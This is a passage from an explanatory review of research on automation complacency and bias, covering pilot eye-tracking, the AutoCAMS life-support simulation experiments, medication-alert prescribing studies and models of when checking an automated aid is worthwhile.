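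This suggests that people can withdraw covert attention from automation even when its display is in front of their eyes. The evidence is not conclusive, because sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so a person's eyes can stay on the manual task even when the two displays overlap. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that missed failures depend only on where the screens are, and it suggests that moving the gauges may not cure complacency.

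Mumaw and Billman list several reasons why a fixation does not prove that a person was attending to what they looked at. A pilot's eyes can stay on an instrument while their mind wanders to a holiday or a family problem, or while they work out a complicated radio instruction. People also overlook things they do not expect. When Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris had viewers follow one part of the action in a video, almost half failed to notice an unexpected event, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

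A missing fixation is better evidence of what someone knows than a fixation is. Someone who never looked at a gauge probably does not know what it showed, while someone who looked may or may not know. Mumaw and Billman point out, however, that pilots can pick up some changes, such as a fast-moving altitude display, in their peripheral vision.

A 2007 study of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens shows how large the difference can be. The aircraft's automation has several modes for controlling height, including one that starts the descent automatically at the planned point and another that keeps the aircraft level. During a simulated cruise, the researchers put the aircraft in the second mode, and a small indicator on the instrument panel showed this.

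Mumaw and Billman recount that four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was on before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine looked at the indicator while it showed the wrong mode but did not act. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. Checking only whether pilots had looked at the indicator would therefore have missed more than half of those who made the error.

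These nine pilots do not fit neatly into the model. They may have looked without taking in the name of the mode, the kind of inattentive checking that Parasuraman and Manzey count as attentional. Or they may have read the name correctly without knowing what the mode would do, a gap in knowledge that the model excludes. Sarter and her colleagues questioned the pilots about the modes and found that gaps in understanding contributed to the problem, as did displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see. The indicator is also not strictly raw data, since it shows what the automation is doing and not how high the aircraft is.

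Researchers therefore need other evidence of what a person took in. Mumaw and Billman suggest watching what pilots do, asking them to talk about what they are noticing, and testing whether they know what each indication means. An experimenter can also briefly hide the display and ask for a reading, much as Manzey and colleagues did when they stopped their simulation after the wrong diagnosis. But people who expect questions about the gauges have a new reason to watch them, so the questions can improve the monitoring they are supposed to measure. Questions at the end of a flight avoid this problem, but by then pilots may have forgotten what they read.

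## Do people who follow wrong advice check less?

On average, people who follow wrong advice have checked it less than people who reject it, and they were often checking less before they received any wrong advice. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that hide the raw data until a participant asks for them. Clicks are less ambiguous than eye movements because a person has to choose to open a hidden reading. Most of these experiments used a simulation called AutoCAMS, which Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology adapted to study automated aids.

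### The AutoCAMS task

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen (and so its pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within target ranges until something breaks. In the version that Manzey and colleagues describe, nine faults can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem, including blocked valves, leaking valves and defective sensors.

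When a fault occurs, a red master alarm comes on and a counter shows how many seconds have passed. The participant has to identify the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the damaged subsystem by hand. If the participant orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and manual control continues until the right repair is complete.

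An automated aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. One version leaves the rest to the participant, another also lists the actions to take, and a third carries out those actions once the participant confirms the diagnosis.

To check the diagnosis, the participant can look at tank levels, gas flows and a graph of each subsystem's recent history. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears again after 10 seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which readings each person opened and when.

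Participants also have the smaller jobs of recording the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and clicking on a communication icon as soon as it appears, which happens at random once or twice a minute. Checking a diagnosis therefore competes with other work, as the shared-attention model assumes.

The participants were engineering students who spent about four hours learning to find the faults without the aid. The researchers then told them that the aid was not perfect and warned them to cross-check its diagnoses. The students therefore knew how to check a diagnosis and knew that they should, which rules out some simple explanations for following a wrong one.

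### Counting the checks

The normative sampling model for AutoCAMS is a list of the readings that a person must open to confirm or reject each diagnosis. Most faults require between two and four. Bahner and colleagues turned this list into a score:

verification score = necessary readings opened ÷ all necessary readings

A score of 0 means the participant accepted the diagnosis without opening any of the necessary readings, and a score of 1 means they opened all of them. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey counted only readings opened between the alarm and the participant's decision on the diagnosis.

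A simplified, made-up fault shows how the score works. The cabin pressure is falling because a nitrogen valve is blocked, but the aid reports that the valve is leaking. Suppose that checking this diagnosis takes three readings:

- The pressure graph shows a fall, which would happen with either fault.
- The nitrogen flow into the cabin is low, which would also happen with either fault.
- The nitrogen tank level is steady. With a leak it would be dropping quickly.

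A student who opens the pressure graph, the flow and the tank level scores 1 and has enough information to reject the aid's diagnosis. A student who opens only the pressure graph and the flow scores 0.67, but has seen only information consistent with the aid's wrong diagnosis. A student who opens only the tank level scores 0.33 and can still tell that the aid is wrong.

The score therefore measures how thorough a student was, which is not quite the same as their chance of catching an error. It weighs all readings equally, although some are more informative, and it doesn't measure whether a student took in what they opened. Over many diagnoses, though, students with low scores will miss the decisive reading more often than those with high scores.

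The list applies only once there is a diagnosis to check. While the aid is silent, researchers have no comparable standard for which readings people should open or how often, so they can only compare one group's clicking with another's.

### Checking before the aid fails

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used AutoCAMS to test whether commission errors are linked to too little checking. They warned all 24 participants that the aid could fail, and half also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Later, after a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one.

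Participants who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked significantly more of the necessary readings afterwards, but not all of them checked fully. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants followed the wrong diagnosis, which works out to five people. These people had generally accepted the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly. However, not everyone who checked too little made the error, as the made-up fault would lead one to expect.

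In the group's first report on this kind of training, from 2006, participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent, according to Bahner and colleagues.

The clearest figures on earlier checking come from an experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which some participants experienced missed alarms during training. On average, the 23 participants whose data they analysed opened only 60% of the necessary readings for the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it. Those participants had opened an average of 49% of those readings, compared with 89% for the participants who caught the error.

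This difference appeared before the failure, as the shared-attention model predicts. It therefore cannot be a result of noticing the failure, whereas some of the eye-tracking differences could be.

The result is still a correlation. Students who found the system confusing might have opened fewer readings because they could make little sense of them, and accepted the wrong diagnosis for the same reason. The hours of training make this less likely but do not rule it out.

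Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check less when the aid also planned or carried out the repair, but the signs of complacency were similar for all three versions of the aid. They also describe an earlier experiment by other researchers in which participants spent more time checking the most automated version. In that experiment, however, participants had a fixed period in which to veto the aid's actions, so the groups differed in time pressure as well as automation.

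### Tired students checked more

In 2011, Manzey's group published an AutoCAMS experiment on sleep loss, with a result they had not expected. Earlier work on supervisory control had found that tired people sample less information, so they might be expected to rely on the aid.

The 32 students each did one session between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and another between 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, when 16 students were rested and 16 were short of sleep.

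At night, students opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% during the day, and took 22.7 seconds to order a repair, compared with 19.6. Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 tired students.

In the rested group, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings across the session, compared with 94.9% for the nine who rejected it. The seven also checked less as the session went on, while the nine did not. For the wrong diagnosis itself, the seven opened 61.5% of the necessary readings and the nine opened all of them.

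Those seven students checked less and less, which looks like learned carelessness, an effect the 88-student experiment had not clearly shown. But the researchers selected them after they had made the error. With so few people, the decline may not reliably show what happens to others who use a good aid for longer.

The researchers suggested that the tired students knew they were at risk of making mistakes and compensated by being more careful. But the students also rated the night session as more effortful and were slower to click on the communication icon. They seem to have kept up the task they considered most important by giving less attention to another.

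This experiment is stronger evidence for the link between checking and commission errors than a simple comparison of people, because the researchers decided who would be tired when the aid failed. But it does not isolate the effect of checking, because sleep loss may also have made the students more cautious about accepting advice after they had looked at the readings. The researchers cite studies in which sleep-deprived people took fewer risks.

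Checking rose by five percentage points, yet the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis fell from 44% to 6%. Across the AutoCAMS experiments, average checking is only a rough guide to how many people will follow a wrong diagnosis.

| Group | Necessary readings opened, on average | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, all participants | 60% | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 20 correct diagnoses, no earlier failure | 92.0% | 3 of 22 (14%) |
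| Manzey and colleagues, 20 correct diagnoses, one earlier failure | 97.4% | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Sleep-loss experiment, rested | 92% | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Sleep-loss experiment, awake over 20 hours | 97% | 1 of 16 (6%) |

The sleep-loss averages include all 32 students in each state, while the error counts come from the 16 who encountered the failure in that state.

The group that checked least made by far the most errors. But two groups that each opened 92% of the necessary readings had error rates of 14% and 44%. The groups were small, so chance could account for much of that gap. An average also hides differences within a group. If 20 people check everything and two check almost nothing, the average is still above 90%, but those two are at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. And some people open every necessary reading and follow the wrong diagnosis anyway, which counting clicks cannot explain.

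### Making people accountable

Holding people accountable for their results is another way to make them more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 181 participants an automated aid and a monitor on which they could check it. Participants who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not held accountable.

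Skitka and her co-authors attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to a failure to take other information into account and partly to participants' belief that the aid's judgement was better than their own. If they were right, accountability could have reduced commission errors by making people check more, trust the aid less after checking, or both. The finding is therefore consistent with the shared-attention model, but it can also be explained without it.

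### Checking medication alerts

The spacecraft valves in AutoCAMS had nothing to do with participants' professions. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera studied a task closer to real work in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019). They asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe drugs for fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to prescribe everything except drugs they thought unsafe.

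Each student worked with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts and with no alerts. The incorrect alerts missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, so a student could make both an omission error and a commission error with the same patient. The students could open a drug reference inside the system at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts could be wrong and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

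When the alerts were incorrect, students who did not open the reference for the relevant drug made more errors of both kinds than those who did. The alerts also seem to have discouraged checking. Significantly fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous drug when the system had failed to flag it than when they had no alerts at all.

When students did use the references, they spent 34% of their time reading them if they had no alerts, 26.6% if the alerts were incorrect and 18.2% if the alerts were correct. With incorrect alerts, students who made a commission error spent 23.6% of their time reading references, and those who avoided it spent 29.7%. The pattern matches the one in AutoCAMS, although the gap is much smaller than the one between 49% and 89%.

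Some of the drop in reading may have been sensible. An alert that names a drug and explains the danger leaves less to look up, which probably helps explain why students read least when the alerts were correct. The change in who opened the reference for a dangerous drug that the system had not flagged is better evidence of a problem, because the system had given students no information about that drug.

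Of the students who opened the right reference, 46% of those with incorrect alerts and 35% of those without alerts still missed the dangerous drug. The students' knowledge must therefore account for some of the errors, and automation cannot be the whole cause.

Lyell and colleagues also varied the number of drugs. Students spent 33.6% of their time on references when prescribing three drugs and 19.5% when prescribing eight. Based on the median time per patient, both come to roughly a minute of reading, so each drug in the longer list got much less attention. But students were about as likely to open the reference for the dangerous drug with either list, and the longer lists had not produced more automation bias in an earlier analysis of the same experiment. Which references people check can therefore matter more than how long they spend on them.

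The experiment had no imposed deadline or competing task, though both are normal on a hospital ward. Even so, Lyell and colleagues thought it "impractical and undesirable" for doctors to verify every prescription. They advised doctors to check when they suspect a problem or when the drug or condition is unfamiliar. Under the much stricter AutoCAMS standard, a person should check everything every time.

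### Is complete checking the right standard?

The AutoCAMS list shows what a person must open to catch every wrong diagnosis, but not whether doing so is worth the time. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers should judge a person's checking against the best strategy for someone with several tasks, and even that strategy will miss some failures. In later work, Moray distinguished between people who check too little, people who check too much, whom he called sceptical, and people who check about the right amount.

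In the simplest case, opening a reading is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the aid is wrong, d is the share of wrong diagnoses that this reading would newly expose, L is the time lost to a wrong repair, and c is the time it takes to open and read the display.

Suppose the aid is wrong one time in ten, a wrong repair wastes 300 seconds, and each reading takes 5 seconds. These numbers and the shares in the table are invented.

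| Reading, in the order opened | Wrong diagnoses it newly exposes | Expected time saved | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 80% | 24 s | 5 s |
| Nitrogen flow | 15% | 4.5 s | 5 s |
| Pressure graph | 5% | 1.5 s | 5 s |

The best strategy here is to open only the tank level. A student who did this every time would have a verification score of 0.33 and would look highly complacent by the AutoCAMS standard. They would also follow 20% of the aid's wrong diagnoses.

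How much the student should check depends on the stakes and the reliability of the aid. If the aid is wrong only one time in 100, even the first reading saves 2.4 seconds on average but takes 5, so the student should not check at all. If a wrong repair could endanger the crew, and we count that harm as equal to 20,000 seconds of lost work, the three readings save an average of 160, 30 and 10 seconds at the same error rate, so the student should open all of them. Complete checking is therefore sensible on a real spacecraft but may be a poor rule in a laboratory game.

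### Can rational neglect be ruled out?

People who check less may be making a reasonable choice, which could be called rational neglect, if the time they save is worth the risk. The AutoCAMS experiments give some good reasons to reject this explanation, but they do not rule it out.

One reason to think that the students who followed the wrong diagnosis checked too little is that they had been told to cross-check the aid's diagnoses. By skipping checks, they fell short of a standard they knew about, whatever the arithmetic suggests. Checking also took only a few clicks per diagnosis. Finally, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had the same task and the same aid, and they opened 89% of the necessary readings, compared with 49% for the others. If 89% was about right, then 49% was probably too little, unless checking took the others much more effort.

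However, checking everything isn't necessarily the best use of a person's time, even when the instructions require it. The students had two other jobs and a counter on the screen that showed how long each fault had lasted. The tired students responded more slowly to the communication icon, which suggests that extra checking slowed their other work. The students also received a fixed payment for completing the study, so they lost no money by following a wrong diagnosis. The main penalty was more time controlling the system by hand.

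A sensible person would also learn from the aid's record, since the students did not know exactly how often it failed. For someone who starts with no idea of how likely a failure is, a standard rule estimates the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong as 1 / (n + 2) after n correct ones. That is about 14% after 5 correct diagnoses, 5% after 18, and 2.6% after 36, the number that the students in the sleep-loss experiment had seen before the aid failed. With the invented costs above, the expected saving from opening the tank level falls from about 34 seconds after 5 correct diagnoses to about 6 after 36, only just more than the 5 seconds it takes. So a decline in checking over a session could come from careful learning as well as from growing carelessness.

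Manzey and colleagues expected people to check less when checking took more effort. Confirming this would not show whether people check less out of carelessness or by rational choice, because a careless person avoids effort and a rational person weighs it against the benefit of checking.

An experiment could separate irrational neglect from a reasonable choice to check less by telling participants how often the aid fails and paying them for both speed and accuracy. The researchers could calculate how many readings each person should open and see whether people adjusted when the stakes changed. Someone who kept skipping the tank level after a wrong repair became much more expensive would be neglecting it irrationally. The AutoCAMS experiments held the stakes constant, so they can't show whether people would have adjusted.

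Whether people skip a reading out of habit or after deciding it isn't worth the effort affects whether researchers should call the behaviour complacency, which by definition falls short of a standard. It matters less for the shared-attention model, because in both cases the person has withdrawn attention from the raw data and can't notice what it would have shown. The difference matters most for the remedy. Warnings and training might help someone with a bad habit, but someone who has made a reasonable trade-off will check more only if checking becomes quicker or mistakes have worse consequences.

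## Why do some people check everything and still follow wrong advice?

People who open every reading they need and still follow wrong advice probably do not take in most of those readings. The evidence comes mainly from two experiments with AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation, and depends on a handful of students. Some of those students may instead have noticed that the readings contradicted the aid and trusted it anyway.

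The shared-attention model explains the errors of students who did not take in the readings, but not the errors of those who took them in and discounted them. Click records cannot distinguish the two groups because both opened the same readings.

### Eleven students who opened everything

Manzey and colleagues ran one of these experiments with 56 engineering students. An aid was available to 42 of them, and the other 14 found and repaired every fault themselves. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

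Up to that point, the aided students had opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, but they skipped a larger share of the steps when a check took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults they could confirm with two readings, and 91.1% for the hardest faults, which also required them to adjust the controls and see what happened. On the hardest faults, students whose aid also carried out the repairs skipped more than the other groups did, usually the adjustments rather than the readings.

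When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. Seven of the 18 had left out at least one necessary check, but the other 11 had opened all the information they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. The students who followed the diagnosis and those who rejected it did not differ significantly in how much of the necessary information they had opened. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, by contrast, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked far less than the others.

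The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right. At the same error rate, about 3 of the aided students would have got it wrong, but 18 did. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without an aid, so the aid probably caused most of the difference.

### Time spent on each reading

Manzey and colleagues also measured how long students spent on each reading, which gives a clue to whether they noticed a conflict. Suppose the aid reports a leaking nitrogen valve, and a student opens the tank level expecting to see it dropping. A student who notices that the level is steady will probably look again and think about what else could be wrong, and so spend longer on the reading than one who doesn't register the level and moves on at the usual pace.

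Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent more time per reading on that fault than on earlier ones, while students who followed it spent about as long per reading as before. The two groups had not differed while the aid was still right.

The researchers doubted that the students who followed the diagnosis had discounted the readings, because those students showed no sign of having dealt with a conflict between the two. They thought the students had kept up the checks they had learned but had stopped attending to the results. They compared this with inattentional blindness, the effect shown in the gorilla video. Unlike viewers of that video, though, the students missed the information they were looking for when they opened the display. Their lapse is more like glancing at a watch and being unable to say the time a moment later.

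The timing result has two weaknesses as evidence against discounting. After 18 correct diagnoses, a student might need only a moment to blame an odd reading on a defective sensor, which was one of the faults AutoCAMS could produce. The average also covers all 18 students who made the error, not just the 11 who had checked everything.

Slowing down is also a result of noticing the conflict, so it helps identify who noticed but does not explain why the others didn't. The shared-attention model places the attentional bias before the failure, yet the two groups did not differ beforehand in the number of readings or the time spent on them. Perhaps most of the students were reading superficially by then, and chance determined who noticed the conflict. The errors would then still be attentional, but these measures could not have predicted who would make them.

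Manzey and colleagues did not consider the result conclusive, so they ran a second experiment in which they asked students what they had seen.

### What the students could report

Reichenbach and colleagues first reported this experiment, with 88 students, in 2010. The 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues reports it again with the same figures, so the students' errors should be counted only once.

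All 88 students used the version of the aid that carried out the repair once they had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, but the session ended after one block or four. This kept the students from guessing when it would end.

After the aid's final wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers compared the answers with the computer's log of what the student had opened.

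Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which was a sign of the fault the aid had wrongly named, when the flow had actually been much lower. The fourth had opened two readings but could not recall how they related to each other.

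Only one of the 11 who followed the aid could report all of the contradictory information, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

The researchers attributed the six incomplete checks and the four failures of recall to withdrawn attention, leaving one case of discounting. If they are right, reminding people to open more readings would have helped only about half of the students who made the error.

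### Can people keep checking but stop reading?

The half of the 88 students who saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session made far fewer errors overall than the other half. The result is less reassuring when the errors are divided by the length of the session.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
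| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit of seeing the aid fail came in the short sessions, when the failure was recent. After 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen it fail were almost as likely to make the error as those who had not. They still opened more of the necessary readings than the other group but did not take significantly longer to verify each diagnosis, so there is no sign that they were reading more carefully.

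The researchers measured trust on a 10-point scale before each block and at the end of the session, hiding the question among 17 others so that students would not guess its purpose. Trust recovered after the early failure but never reached the level of the group that had seen no early failure. The final failure reduced it again, but by less than the first one had. Among students who had not seen an early failure, the final one lowered trust to slightly below its starting level.

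The students may have learned from the early failure to keep clicking, but become less attentive again to what they opened as their trust recovered. Manzey and colleagues concluded, more hopefully, that the near-perfect checking persisted and so kept the risk of error low. The two errors after 20 correct diagnoses are too few to decide between these views, because a change from 0 in 22 to 2 in 22 could easily be chance. A larger experiment could test whether checks become less attentive by questioning students soon after a failure and again much later.

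### Phantom memory

The three students who reported a standard nitrogen flow falsely remembered something that supported the aid. Airline pilots have made a similar mistake. In a 1998 flight-simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots a false automated warning of an engine fire while the other engine indications were normal. When the pilots later explained their decisions, many recalled supporting signs of a fire that had never appeared, an error known as phantom memory.

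These signs were never there, so the pilots could not have seen them and remembered them slightly wrong. They probably filled in what usually accompanies a real fire. The students may have done the same, recalling the flow they would have expected if the aid had been right. If so, they never took in the actual reading.

Phantom memory also makes recall a less trustworthy test of what people knew when they decided. A student could have seen that the flow was low, decided to trust the aid anyway, and a minute later remembered a flow that fitted the decision. The researchers would have classified that student as looking but not seeing, when the student had actually seen the reading and discounted it.

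### How common are errors after complete checking?

Three AutoCAMS experiments allow a comparison of how many commission errors came after complete checking.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had checked incompletely | Had checked completely | Share after complete checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | 13 or 14 | 3 or 4 | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 | 61% |
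| Manzey and colleagues, 88 students | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 | 45% |

The counts in the row for Bahner and colleagues were calculated from the percentages they reported. Across the three experiments, 19 or 20 of 46 errors (a little over 40%) came after complete checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes an even split in an earlier report of what appears to be the 56-student experiment, but the 2012 paper reports 11 errors after complete checking and 7 after incomplete checking.

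The sleep-loss experiment reports only an average. Based on that average, at most four of the seven rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis could have opened every necessary reading.

The shares are very uncertain because there were so few errors. For the 88-student experiment, a 95% confidence interval around 45% runs from about 21% to 72%. The experiments also differed in training, the aid's history of failures and how much people checked, so the pooled figure does not estimate a fixed human tendency.

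When almost everyone checks everything, the share in the last column can be high even if complete checking prevents many errors. Suppose 90 of 100 students check everything and 10% of them follow a wrong diagnosis, while the other 10 skip something and 50% of them follow it. Nine of the 14 errors, about 64%, then come from students who checked everything, even though those students were one-fifth as likely to make an error as the others.

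This may partly explain why the share was so much lower in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, where students checked much less on average. It cannot fully explain the 56-student experiment, because the students who made the error had opened about as much information as those who avoided it.

### Could the students have noticed the contradiction?

Looking but not seeing is one of several possible explanations for the errors after complete checking. The easiest alternative to reject is that the students did not understand the readings. They had passed a test after their training, and Manzey and colleagues describe the contradictions as unequivocal. Using the aid had not eroded their ability to diagnose faults, either. When the aided students in the 56-student experiment went back to working alone, they correctly identified about as many faults as they had at the start, and did so faster.

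Even so, trained students working without an aid misdiagnosed about 9% of faults in the middle part of the experiment. At that rate, around 4 of the 42 aided students would have misdiagnosed the critical fault for reasons unrelated to the aid. Misunderstanding could therefore account for a few of the 18 errors but not most of them. The student in the later experiment who could not say how two readings related may have seen both numbers but not compared them, which is a failure of reasoning as much as of attention.

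Forgetting is harder to rule out. The students answered the questions right after making their decision, and 73 of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis remembered all the necessary information. If those who followed the diagnosis had forgotten at the same rate, about 5%, it would be extremely unlikely for four of the five to fail to remember it.

But this comparison favours the people who noticed something wrong. A reading that contradicts the aid is surprising and important, so they had good reason to remember it. A student who thought everything was normal had no reason to keep the numbers in mind. To allow for this, researchers could stop the simulation after a correct diagnosis and ask the same questions. If students usually remembered routine readings well, failing to recall the contradictory one would be much stronger evidence that they had never taken it in.

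Forgetting also does not easily explain why three students gave the same wrong answer. Someone who had forgotten a reading might say so or guess at random, but these three reported what the aid's diagnosis implied. This suggests that the aid influenced them, either while they were reading the display or when they answered the question.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs, could have produced the same answers. A student who expected a standard flow might have glanced at the display and read it as standard. Manzey and colleagues thought this unlikely because the readings clearly contradicted the aid. That is a good reason to doubt that students interpreted an ambiguous reading generously, but a weaker reason to doubt that they misread the display at a glance, since people can misread even a clear number when they expect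 a particular value.

In that case, confirmation bias and inattention are hard to separate. The student reads the display too superficially to correct an expectation, and relies on it instead. Both accounts predict that the student will not slow down and will later report a standard flow, but they suggest different remedies. Making the student read more carefully would help if the glance was too brief, while hiding the aid's diagnosis until the student had read the display would remove the expectation.

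Hindsight justification remains the strongest rival explanation. In this case, the student notices the low flow, follows the aid anyway and then gives an account that makes the decision look sensible. The student need not be lying, since a phantom memory can seem real. Stopping the simulation immediately gave students less time to construct such an account, and they had not yet seen whether the repair would work. But they already knew what they had decided, and the unexpected stop may have made them suspect a mistake.

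The time per reading in the 56-student experiment is evidence against hindsight justification, because people who had noticed and considered a conflict should have slowed down. However, the researchers reported recall only for the 88-student experiment, and they reported no comparable analysis of time per reading for the 11 errors in it. The two findings support each other only if students in both experiments made the error for the same reasons. Measuring time and recall in the same people would show whether the students who could not report the low flow had also read it at their usual speed.

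Looking but not seeing is the best single explanation for these errors because it fits the unchanged pace, the poor recall and the direction of the wrong answers, but it need not explain all of them. The experiment had five such errors, so misclassifying even one or two students would change the result considerably.

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than they did without it, mainly because they followed its advice even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. Pilots receive those sensations whether or not they decide to check anything, so counting their checks would not help to show whether they failed to attend to the sensations or gave them too little weight.

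### Does this make the model hard to refute?

Researchers have counted errors made after complete checking both for and against an attentional explanation. In 2008, Bahner and colleagues divided commission errors into those caused by complacency and those caused by a decision-making problem, in which people had opened all the necessary information. They put the 20% of errors that followed complete checking in the second group. Two years later, Reichenbach and colleagues wrote that such errors might look like discounting but were more likely to be failures of attention, in which people looked at the information without seeing it.

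The researchers had reason to make the change, because they had new evidence on time per reading and then on recall, as well as a precedent in the experiment that placed an automated display over a manual one and still found complacency. But the change risks making the model impossible to test with click records, since a person who skips a reading and a person who opens every reading and still errs would both be said to have withdrawn attention.

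The definition of complacency adds to the difficulty. The AutoCAMS standard lists only which readings to open, and 11 students met it by opening them all. Manzey and colleagues therefore called only the other seven "complacent", though they still used attention to explain why the 11 followed the wrong advice. To cover both groups with one measurable concept, researchers would also need a standard for how thoroughly a person should take in each reading, and a way to measure this before anything goes wrong.

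Asking people what they saw makes the model refutable in principle. A person who opened every reading, can report the contradiction and still followed the aid is a clear exception to the attentional explanation. The 88-student experiment found one such person among 11. If it had found eight, the researchers could hardly have claimed that attention explained most of the errors.

In practice, though, the classification tends to overcount attention failures. Forgetting and phantom memory can both make a student who discounted a reading look like one who never took it in. A student who had not noticed the flow could also guess correctly that it was low, and so look like one who discounted it, but this seems less likely when the aid's diagnosis pointed to a standard flow.

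People who check incompletely can also be discounting the evidence they find. A student might open the one reading that exposes the aid's error, notice the contradiction, decide to trust the aid and therefore skip the rest. The log would show an incomplete check, and the researchers would attribute the student's error to withdrawn attention. They did not report what the six students who checked incompletely could recall, so some of them may also have known that the evidence was against the aid.

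The single clear case of discounting is therefore better understood as a minimum. Even if every case were classified correctly, one in 11 would be compatible with a true share of about 2% to 38%. Discounting is unlikely to cause most commission errors in this task, but these results don't show that it is rare.

A stronger test would require students to show that they had taken in each reading before they decided on a diagnosis. In AutoCAMS, they already type in the carbon dioxide level every minute. Researchers could ask one group to type in each reading they opened while checking a diagnosis, and another to check as usual. If most errors after complete checking came from not taking in the readings, they should nearly disappear among students who typed the values. If students typed a low nitrogen flow and still confirmed a diagnosis that required a standard flow, they would have made the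 error despite recording the reading that contradicted it.

Typing a value might also make students think harder about what it means, so a fall in errors would not prove that inattention alone had caused them. Errors that remained would be more informative, because the researchers would have a record, made before the decision, of what the student knew. The shared-attention model could not explain those errors as inattention to the reading. Either the student had not worked out what the value implied, or the student had worked it out and trusted the aid more.

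## Does advice from a computer change where people look?

Advice from a computer changes where people look. A mark on an image draws the eyes to that spot, and in some experiments people also examined less of the rest of the image. It is much less clear whether looking less makes people follow wrong advice, because most of these experiments included few cases of wrong advice or averaged gaze across right and wrong advice.

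### Attention drawn and attention withdrawn

Suppose a radiologist spends 30 seconds on a mammogram, a breast X-ray. Without help, they look at one bright spot for 5 seconds and at everything else for 25. When software marks the spot, they look at it for 10 seconds and at everything else for 20. The total viewing time is the same, but the mark has shifted attention from the rest of the image to that spot.

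The shared-attention model predicts the withdrawal, because a radiologist has less reason to search an image that the software is already searching. The model isn't needed to explain the other effect, since almost any bright box on an image will attract the eyes. A mark can also cause withdrawal without any complacency by using up time, as the conflict alerts may have done for the Swedish air traffic controllers.

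Looking less at unmarked areas should lead to omission errors, because a tumour that the software missed lies in one of those areas. The effect of looking more at a false mark is less clear. The radiologist looks directly at the evidence that could expose the mistake, which should help them reject the mark, but they may also start to worry about a harmless shadow that they would otherwise have passed over.

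Commission errors at a marked spot are hard to explain in terms of attention, because the person has probably looked at the relevant raw data more than they would have without the mark. They must have either failed to take in what they saw or discounted it. But if the computer gives only a verdict on the whole image, a person can accept it without looking at the image, so withdrawn attention could cause both omission and commission errors.

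### A verdict with no location

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested this kind of verdict with 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, then went grey except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse. The computer recorded how much of the image they uncovered. They had either 5 or 10 seconds to decide.

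For half of the 240 images, an aid indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a threat, but not where. It was wrong on 9 of every 60 images (15%), with eight false alarms and one missed weapon. The experimenters told participants that it could make both kinds of mistake.

Participants uncovered less of the bags that held no weapon before deciding when they had the aid. One participant did not search these bags at all with the aid. Participants who had only 5 seconds also searched less of these bags, but they did not depend on the aid more than those who had 10 seconds.

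Some of this saving was sensible. In each block of 60 images, the aid cleared 23 bags and was wrong about one (4%). It flagged 37 and was wrong about eight (22%). Someone who knew these rates would stop searching sooner after "no threat" than after "threat".

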